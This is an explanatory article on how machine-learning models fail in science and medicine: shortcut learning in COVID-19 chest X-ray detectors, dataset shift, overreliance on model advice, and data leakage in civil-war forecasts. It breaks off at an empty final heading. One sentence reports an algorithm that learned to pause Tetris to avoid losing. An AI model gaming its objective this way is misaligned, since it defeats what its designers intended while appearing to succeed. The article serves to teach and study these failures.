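# Machine-learning failures in science and medicine, and whether they recur in chatbots, image generators and self-driving cars

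## How a model learns from data, and three ways this goes wrong

In machine learning, a part of artificial intelligence, programmers collect examples, such as chest X-rays with the diagnosis attached, and fit a program to them instead of writing out the rules it follows. The fitted program is a *model*, and the examples are its *training data*. Hospitals use models to read scans and warn of illness, and scientists use them to forecast the weather. Companies build chatbots, image generators and self-driving cars with the same methods.

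Researchers have documented three failures in detail in science and medicine, where people usually find out later what the diagnosis or the weather actually was: a model can rely on a misleading cue, it can be given data that differ from its training data, and people can trust its output when it is wrong. How far these failures recur in chatbots, image generators and self-driving cars is less settled, and the answer depends on exactly what each failure is.

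### Training as a search for the lowest average error

Suppose a hospital has $n$ chest X-rays. Write $x_i$ for the pixels of film number $i$ and $y_i$ for the correct diagnosis, its label. Developers choose a family $F$ of candidate models, today usually a neural network, which is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They also choose a loss $\ell$, a penalty that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. Training then looks for

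$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

that is, the candidate with the lowest average penalty over the examples. The computer works out which small change to each adjustable number would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats the step many thousands of times. To estimate how the result will do on new cases, developers keep back some examples as *test data* and score the finished model on them.

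The formula contains inputs, labels and a penalty, but no information about why an input and a label go together. If a tumour's shadow and a technician's sticker predict the diagnosis equally well, they lower the average penalty equally. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

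Chatbots start from the same objective. The input is a stretch of text, the label is the next word or piece of a word, and the penalty is high when the model gives the actual next piece a low probability. Developers then train the model on example conversations and adjust it towards answers that earn high scores from human raters, other models or automatic checks. For most image generators, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a model to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description.

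### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the data at hand but not in general. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, but a photograph of a cow on a beach may not. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to use instead of the evidence its developers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many known failures under this name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks (the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models) but fail under more challenging conditions.

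As a small demonstration, they also trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures from the same source also fit all three rules, so a high score on them cannot show which rule the network uses. This is true even if the test has no data leakage (information that would be missing in real use).

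A worked example shows how strong the pull of a shortcut can be. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a disease. A marker on the X-ray film, perhaps a tag from one ward's machine, matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training cases. A genuine sign in the lung matches it in 85%. Given the diagnosis, the two cues are independent. Bayes' rule then says that the log odds of disease are the sum of one term for each cue:

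$$\log\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid \text{marker, sign})}{P(\text{well}\mid \text{marker, sign})} = \pm\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \pm \log\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx \pm 2.94 \pm 1.73,$$

with a plus where the cue points to disease and a minus where it points to health. When the cues conflict, the marker outweighs the sign by 1.21, which is odds of about 3.4 to 1. So the best possible combination of the two cues always gives the marker's answer. The lung sign changes only the model's confidence: about 99% when the cues agree and 77% when they conflict.

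Now move the model to a hospital where the marker is random.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy where the marker is random |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of marker and lung sign | 95% | 50% |
| Lung sign alone | 85% | 85% |

The combined rule is now right in 85% of the cases where the cues agree and 15% of those where they conflict, which averages to 50%. Its stated confidence is still 99% and 77%, respectively. More films from the first hospital would not help, because they would only make the estimates of 95% and 85% more precise. More evidence from the lung would help, because two independent signs that are each 85% reliable add up to 3.47, enough to outweigh the marker.

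Arjovsky and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment. They trained networks to label images of handwritten digits, where the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. They coloured the images so that colour predicted the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another. In the test set they reversed the link, so colour was right only 10% of the time. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given greyscale images scored about 73% on both.

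If anything, the log-odds argument understates how much real networks rely on shortcuts, because it assumes that they weigh cues by how well each one predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial datasets, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut less often, but networks still relied on the shortcut when the researchers amplified its signal enough. Purely linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one nonlinear layer produced it, and deeper networks showed more.

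The effect is just as easy to produce in real scans. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to pick out the slices that contain a tumour in breast MRI scans from a collection of more than 900 cancer patients. In one training set, every tumour slice came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla scanner. The networks reached 99% accuracy on held-back patients whose slices followed the same pattern, but 52% to 55% on patients whose slices did not. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients scored 77% to 82% on this second group, even though the smallest of their training sets had fewer images than the 1.5-versus-3-tesla set. A person cannot see the difference between the two scanners' images, so looking through the data would not have exposed the problem.

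However, not every spurious correlation becomes a shortcut. When Won and colleagues tied the tumour label to the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery instead, test accuracy stayed between 69% and 77%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) discusses a test of 20 large pathology models on tissue images from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. This suggests that those models could use the centre as a cue, but does not prove that their diagnoses depend on it. A stronger test is to change the cue while keeping the tissue the same, or to break the link between cue and label, and see whether the models' answers change.

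The literature has other names for this problem, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) criticizes the confusing terminology. The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. Training by reward has the same weakness as training by label. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing instead of learning to play it.

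### Measures of accuracy

Accuracy can be misleading when a disease is rare, because a model that calls everyone healthy will be right almost every time. Medical studies therefore use other measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who are ill.

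Most models give a score, and the hospital or the manufacturer picks the threshold above which the score sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms. Researchers can compare models without fixing a threshold by using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

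A good AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms, because AUROC does not depend on how common the illness is. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on 1,000 patients of whom 200 are ill, raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are ill, the same model with the same AUROC raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and its positive predictive value drops to 16%.

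### Dataset shift

That drop is an example of *dataset shift*, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, distinguish shift caused by moving a model to a new institution from shift that builds up over time within one. Researchers check for the first kind through *external validation*, testing the model on data from a place or period not used to build it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

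The usual way to sort such changes, which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) apply to medicine in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, starts from the joint probability of inputs and outcomes. It factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

**A change in the inputs**, or covariate shift, alters $P(x)$ but not $P(y\mid x)$. For example, a model trained on brain scans from a high-resolution research scanner may be used in a clinic with weaker machines. This can cause errors because the model learns the relation between $x$ and $y$ only where it has training examples. A model that had learned the true relation for every possible input would be unaffected. Castro and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data.

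**A change in how common each outcome is**, or prevalence shift, alters $P(y)$ but not $P(x\mid y)$. Influenza causes much the same symptoms in January as in July, but it is far more common in January, so a person with a fever and a cough is far more likely to have it then. A model fitted to winter patients will therefore overestimate the probability of flu in summer.

**A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes**, or concept shift, alters $P(y\mid x)$ itself. Troponin is a protein that enters the blood when the heart is damaged. Finlayson and colleagues explain that older troponin tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in many other conditions. A positive result in a patient's record is therefore weaker evidence of a heart attack than it used to be.

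Real changes often mix these types. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tracked the inputs to a model for emergency patients from 2018 to 2023. The patients' mean age rose by 1.7 years and their recorded complaints changed markedly. A second model, trained to tell these visits from those of 2016 and 2017, reached an AUROC of 0.70, whereas it could have done no better than 0.5 if the inputs had not shifted.

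The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that rescaling a model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, but may make matters much worse if the real cause is a new scanner. Monitoring the outputs doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. Given 250 mammography examinations, a detector that compared only the model's outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the detectors that compared features of the images detected at least 80%.

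Shift and shortcuts are separate failures that often occur together. In the worked example, the marker caused no harm until the film came from another hospital, where the marker's relation to the diagnosis was different. But a model that uses no shortcut can still fail on a patient or a storm unlike any in its training data.

### Overreliance and underreliance

The third failure lies with the person who reads the output. That person can accept or reject the advice, and the advice can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes:

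| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

*Overreliance*, which many papers call automation bias, has a long history in breast screening. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, gives the example of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Preliminary studies suggested that the software helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they performed worse with it.

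Researchers need both rows of the table to judge how people use advice. For example, a doctor who is right 75% of the time alone could accept everything from a model that is right 80% of the time. The doctor's accuracy would rise and underreliance would be zero, but all of the model's errors would reach patients. Researchers also need a comparison to show that bad advice *caused* a mistake, since the doctor might have made the same one unaided. Good experiments either give some participants no advice or record each participant's answer before the advice appears.

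### Advising, supervised and independent systems

The effect of a wrong output depends on the human's role. Some systems only advise. A diagnostic model or a chatbot produces an answer, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. Other systems act by themselves while a person supervises. Overreliance then means failing to step in, and the supervisor may have only a second or two to notice an error. When a system acts without supervision, nobody is there to reject its output, so an error caused by a shortcut or a shift takes effect unless another safeguard catches it.

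For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE International rates such differences on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which SAE calls partial driving automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for the driving. Carmakers and regulators commonly call such systems *driver assistance*, though SAE uses that name only for Level 1, where the car either steers or controls its speed, but not both. At Level 4, an *automated driving system* does all the driving within set limits, such as a particular city or certain weather, and does not depend on a human to take over.

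## Chest X-ray models that detected where an image came from instead of COVID-19

In 2020, researchers published dozens of models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind and found that most of their accuracy came from shortcuts. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), traces the failure from how the images were collected to individual cues, such as the lettering on a film.

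### Positive and negative films from different places

COVID-19 was new, so few X-rays of patients with the disease were available. Developers often took their positive X-rays from one public collection and their negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the two collections matched the diagnosis perfectly. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding". Confounding means that another factor, here the source of the X-ray, varies with the disease.

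DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset the same way. Their positive films came from a collection of 408 images of 262 patients, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Their negative films were 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at one American hospital. They built a second dataset that they expected to be cleaner, because all of its films came from the Valencia region of Spain and one research team had published them. But its 96,270 negative films came from a single hospital, while its 1,596 positive films came from several hospitals and a later period.

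The model was DenseNet-121, a standard image network that several of the published COVID-19 detectors also used. It had already learned to sort ordinary photographs. The researchers replaced its last layer with 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other findings, and trained the whole network on the X-rays. They kept all films of any one patient on the same side of the split between training and test data. DeGrave and colleagues then tested each model on held-back films from its own dataset and on films from the other one:

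| Training data | AUROC on the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American negatives, positives from papers and websites | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish negatives and positives | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing scores 0.5, the first model lost about half of its advantage over it, and the second lost about 60%. Drawing all the X-rays from one region did not reduce the loss.

The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because large networks are especially prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models had the same gap. Another possible explanation was a concept shift, meaning that the link between image and label differed between the datasets. Films chosen for journals probably show clearer disease than the Spanish films, whose labels came from laboratory tests. However, the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had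 noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

### Finding the cues

A drop in AUROC suggests a shortcut but does not identify it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore drew saliency maps, which give each pixel a score for its influence on the model's output. Their method gives pixel $i$ of film $x$ the score

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

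where $f$ is the model, $x'$ is a randomly chosen COVID-negative film from the training data, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In words, the computer blends the film with a negative one in varying proportions and records how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the same pixel in negative films and the model is sensitive to that difference.

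The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the letters technicians place on a film to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two collections. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and arrows that appeared only in the films from papers and websites. Radiologists do not routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19.

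Next, the researchers trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative films look positive and the other to do the reverse. Each had to undo the other's changes, which kept the altered film close to the original. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the borders. The COVID-19 models reliably assigned the altered films to the opposite class. More recently, *RoentMod* (2025) presents a generator that modifies chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts.

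The most direct evidence came from editing films by hand. In one pair, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative film. The negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one in two. The positive film's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score by more.

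The models also responded strongly to the patient's position. Positive films tended to show the shoulders at the top edge of the image. When the researchers moved the shoulders in one negative film to the top corners, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose more than 600-fold, but the predicted probability was still below 1%. A single cue therefore did not always determine the prediction.

### Why a good result on outside data is not enough

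External validation exposed the shortcuts in this case, but it can also miss them. A model's score drops only if the link between the cue and the disease differs in the outside data. For example, if 60% of COVID-positive patients and 40% of negative ones are men at both the training and test hospitals, a model that detects only the patient's sex will have an AUROC of 0.60 at both. External validation would not reveal that the model uses no information about the lungs.

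DeGrave and colleagues showed that models can still detect cues of this kind in X-rays from outside sources. They trained networks to recognize the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and AUROC stayed at about 0.95 or higher on outside films. Beam direction is a plausible shortcut at almost any hospital because staff usually X-ray standing patients from back to front, but often use the front-to-back view for people too ill to stand. In the Spanish data, 58% of the positive films and 5% of the negative ones had the front-to-back view. A model that used only this difference would have an AUROC of 0.77.

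In the other dataset the relation was reversed, with 26% of positive films and 40% of negative ones taken from front to back, so beam direction alone cannot explain why the models in this study did better than guessing on outside data. The patient's position in the frame is a more likely explanation, because it differed between positive and negative films in similar ways in both datasets. The paper concludes that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is a reasonable inference but not a measurement, because about half of the advantage over guessing disappeared on outside data and nobody knows how much of the rest came from cues that both datasets shared.

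### How widespread the problem was

Roberts and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19, or predicted its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. Their search of papers from January to early October 2020 found 2,212 studies, of which 62 documented their methods well enough for a full assessment. They judged none of the 62 fit for clinical use. They rated 55 at high risk of bias in at least one respect, such as the choice of patients, and 48 used only test data from the same source as the training data.

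Sixteen of the papers used a public set of pneumonia X-rays as their comparison group, often without mentioning that the patients were children aged one to five. A model trained on these X-rays and on those of adults with COVID-19 could do well just by telling children from adults. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an X-ray came from with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and could predict a COVID-19 diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.68.

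These failures probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. Health Imaging reports that a research team tracked another COVID-19 model in live use. It was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% for radiologists, though it had done much better on two public datasets.

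### Chest drains and deliberately skewed data

The same failure occurs when all the films come from one hospital. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a film with a drain usually shows a patient who has already been diagnosed. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained a network on up to 24,000 films to separate patients with a pneumothorax from patients who had neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. AUROC was 0.85 when the ill patients had drains and 0.77 when they did not. On films from another hospital, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. An earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. The models did worst on untreated patients, who would benefit most from a correct diagnosis.

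Drained and undrained patients may differ in other ways, such as how far the lung has collapsed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, avoided this uncertainty by creating the spurious correlation themselves. They first confirmed that networks could predict personal attributes from a chest X-ray, with an AUROC of 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for obesity in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. Then they selected training patients so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, and tested the model on patients in whom the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated.

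When sex matched the diagnosis in training, AUROC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on unskewed data. For pneumonia, it fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in one large public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in another. Skewing the data by pacemaker caused no such drop, although few patients had one and the estimate was imprecise. Because the researchers controlled the skew and kept the training sets similar in size, the drops are good evidence that the correlation between sex and diagnosis caused them.

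### Remedies and their limits

**Balanced collection** removes the cause of the problem. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a test of this advice. The researchers trained one model on COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, and another on a dataset of similar size from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where the positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals and months.

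| Training data | AUROC on the same source | AUROC on three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A developer who had looked only at the first column would have chosen the wrong model. Balanced collection is slow, though, which is a serious drawback at the start of an epidemic. It also balances only the factors that the collectors think of. Positive and negative patients at the same hospital can still differ in age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, and these differences can recur at the outside hospitals.

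Masking hides everything except the lungs, including side markers and shoulders, but it cannot remove cues inside the lungs, such as sharpness and contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used detector networks trained on normal films, half of them altered in sharpness or contrast, so the detectors could learn nothing about COVID-19. They still separated positive from negative films in COVIDx, with an AUROC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On the three outside datasets they scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classification and still found signs of dataset bias.

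**Reweighting** makes some training films count more than others, so that cue and diagnosis become unrelated. If $c$ is the cue and $y$ the diagnosis, each film gets the weight

$$w(c,y) = \frac{P(c)\,P(y)}{P(c,y)}.$$

In the earlier example with the 95% marker, films that follow the pattern get a weight of about 0.53, and films that break it get a weight of 10. The model then depends heavily on a few unusual films, so any oddity among them has a large effect. If the marker matches the diagnosis in every film, as it did in the early COVID-19 datasets, $P(c,y)$ is zero for the missing combinations and there are no films to reweight. Reweighting also requires developers to know the cue and record it for each film.

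Jabbour and colleagues tried a remedy that does not require knowing which cue the model relies on. They trained a network to recognize pneumonia in unskewed data, then retrained only its last layer to detect heart failure in data skewed by age. On an unskewed test set, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 after ordinary training. The test set had only 111 patients, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The method also requires unskewed data for a related disease.

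### Tests of larger models in 2025 and 2026

The results up to 2022 all concern fairly small networks trained for one task. Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. The model converts each image into a list of numbers called features, and developers can then fit a simple classifier to these features for each disease.

These features still contain a lot of information about where an image came from. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 models on images of blood cells. A simple classifier identified which of four scanners had made an image with 99.7% accuracy on average, but identified which of five types of white blood cell it showed with only 89.1% accuracy. This alone does not prove that diagnoses depend on the scanner. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026)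 gives another reason for caution, since it found that the site of a brain scan can be identified even from an untrained network. The evidence is stronger for tissue images. According to *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), de Jong and colleagues found that all ten pathology models they tested strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and that the models' errors were linked to the centre.

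In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tested directly whether chest X-ray models rely on age and sex to make diagnoses. Sharma removed the parts of the models' features that best separated older from younger patients and men from women, then refitted the disease classifier. In three models, AUROC for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs fell by 0.013 to 0.026. This drop alone doesn't prove that the models used a shortcut, because ageing and disease can change an image in similar ways, so removing signs of age may also remove signs of disease. Sharma therefore repeated the test on pairs of ill and healthy patients of the same sex and nearly the same age. Age and sex can't help a model tell such patients apart, but losing signs of disease would still lower its AUROC. Any loss within these pairs was too small for the test to detect (less than 0.005), which suggests that the original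 drop came from a shortcut. That shortcut contributed far less than the cues in the COVID-19 models of 2020.

It is harder to judge whether MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports, relies on chest drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without, a much smaller gap than in the older studies. However, according to automatic labels, both ill and healthy patients in the first group had drains, and nobody in the second group did. A drain therefore could not help to separate ill from healthy patients within either group, so the gap could be small even if MedCLIP relied on drains. The labels were also unreliable. The researchers examined five images closely and found unlabelled drains in three. They cite an earlier study by Sourget and colleagues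 in which six models of this type all did better on X-rays with drains.

Removing an unwanted cue from the features has had mixed results. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) includes a test in which a simple classifier identified the hospital that tissue images came from with an AUROC of 0.978 to 0.999. Rescaling the features separately for each hospital prevented the classifier from doing this, but tumour detection at new hospitals did not improve. One model's score barely changed, from 0.877 to 0.872, and the other two fell from 0.977 to 0.929 and from 0.957 to 0.925. Sharma found that a small neural network could still predict age from features after a standard method had prevented simpler classifiers from doing so. Further training can even strengthen a shortcut. On a small set of eye photographs, it nearly doubled the link between age and the glaucoma score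 in healthy eyes without changing AUROC.

General-purpose chatbots can also respond to demographic cues. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, varying the patient's stated race and sex. The study found ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups when the models received basic instructions, and none when they were asked to reason step by step. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions.

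## Civil-war forecasts and cancer microbes: results produced by leaked data

The COVID-19 models scored well on held-back X-rays because those X-rays contained the same misleading cues as the training data. A more basic cause of wrong test scores is *data leakage*, which occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model or the person building it before the test. Leakage matters most in research where the score is itself the finding, for example when political scientists conclude from a model's accuracy on past civil wars that such wars are predictable. Nobody then puts the model to practical use, so no later mistakes reveal that the score was too high.

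### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answer that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They distinguish eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score a model on the examples they trained it on |
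| Joint pre-processing | They fill gaps in the test data with a method fitted to training and test data together |
| Joint feature selection | They use the test cases to decide which measurements the model will receive |
| Duplicates | The same scan is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate features | A model "predicts" high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs |
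| Temporal leakage | A model forecasts the events of 1990 after training on data from 1995 |
| Dependent samples | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Sampling bias | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases, which are the hardest |

Earlier writers did not count sampling bias as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces a spurious correlation and an inflated score. Under this broad definition, leakage overlaps with the problem in the COVID-19 datasets. It still differs from a shortcut, which is a rule that a model has learned, because leakage is a fault in the data or the test.

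### How pure noise can pass a test

Joint feature selection looks harmless, but a small example shows how much damage it can do. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 measurements for each patient. Every measurement is either high or low, and a coin flip decides which, so none has anything to do with the illness. The researcher looks for measurements that match the diagnosis, meaning that they are high in ill patients and low in healthy ones. A typical measurement matches in about 50 patients, but among 10,000 some will do much better by luck. The expected number that match in at least 66 patients is

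$$10{,}000 \times \sum_{k=66}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 9.$$

The researcher keeps these nine, which match in about 67% of patients on average, and predicts illness whenever at least five of them are high. Since the nine are independent of one another, the prediction is right with a probability of about

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.67^{k}\,0.33^{9-k} \approx 0.86.$$

The researcher divides the patients into 50 for training and 50 for testing only after choosing the nine measurements. The accuracy is about 86% in both halves because those measurements were chosen for their chance agreement with the diagnoses across all 100 patients.

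| Patients used to choose the nine measurements | Expected accuracy on the 50 test patients | Expected accuracy on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 86% | 50% |
| The 50 training patients only | 50% | 50% |

The researcher could truthfully write that the model was fitted to one half of the patients and tested on the other. A larger sample reduces the error but does not remove it. With 1,000 patients, the same procedure would give about 63%. The danger is therefore greatest in fields with many measurements and few patients. Kapoor and Narayanan's list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes a review that found pitfalls of this type in 23 of 41 genomics papers.

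### Four forecasts of civil war

Political scientists have long used logistic regression to study civil war. In this method, each input, such as national income, raises or lowers the log odds of war by a fixed amount per unit. Starting in 2016, several papers reported that more complex models predicted war far better. These models combine many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

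Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers on the subject from 2016 to May 2021. Twelve of them predicted civil war, used separate test data, and shared their complete data and code. Four of the twelve claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and those four were the only ones with leaks.

The most instructive leak is in a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the rest of the data, and they ran it on the training and test data together. That data included whether each country had a war, so the program used the answers to fill in the inputs. For one important variable, agricultural exports as a share of the economy, the original values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the filled-in values fell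 into separate narrow ranges.

This also explains why the complex models gained more from the leak. A decision tree can learn that a value within a narrow range means peace, while logistic regression can only learn whether higher values make war more likely or less likely.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the data that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in, so their results have the same problem. Wang also shuffled the years before dividing the data, which let the models train on later years than those they predicted. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) shuffled the years too, and gave their models inputs that contained the answer, such as the number of civil wars in progress. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the re-analysis, gives the scores before and after correction. The first three rows show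 AUROCs and the last shows accuracy.

| Paper | Reported: best complex model | Reported: best logistic regression | Corrected: best complex model | Corrected: best logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

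The accuracy of 0.974 in the last row is easy to reach because Kaufman and colleagues predicted whether a war was under way, not whether one would start, and wars often last for years. A rule that repeats the previous year's outcome scores 0.975.

The corrected figures remove the evidence that complex models are better, but do not prove that they can never be. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against judging any model on test data that are 95% missing, even after a correct repair. The test data also contained few new civil wars (19 for Muchlinski and colleagues, 29 for Colaresi and Mahmood), so small differences between models mean little. Nine of the twelve papers reported no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them, which had no leak, reported an AUROC of 0.85 on test data with 11 new wars, for which Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

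### How common leakage is

The list at Princeton University, last updated in May 2024, covers 41 papers from 30 fields, which together found errors of this kind in 648 papers. The largest entry, a review of machine learning in law, found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

These numbers show that leakage is widespread, but they can't be turned into a rate. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported errors, so a field whose reviewers found none would not be on the list. Many entries also criticize only one or a few papers and give no total. On the other hand, reviewers could have missed leaks, since most read only the published text and many leaks are visible only in the code, so Kapoor and Narayanan describe their survey as a lower bound.

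The count also depends on the definition. The 2022 list included all 62 of the COVID-19 imaging papers that Roberts and colleagues had reviewed, whereas the current list includes 16. Leakage makes a paper's evidence weaker than it seemed, but the conclusion may still be true.

### Microbes that were not in the tumours

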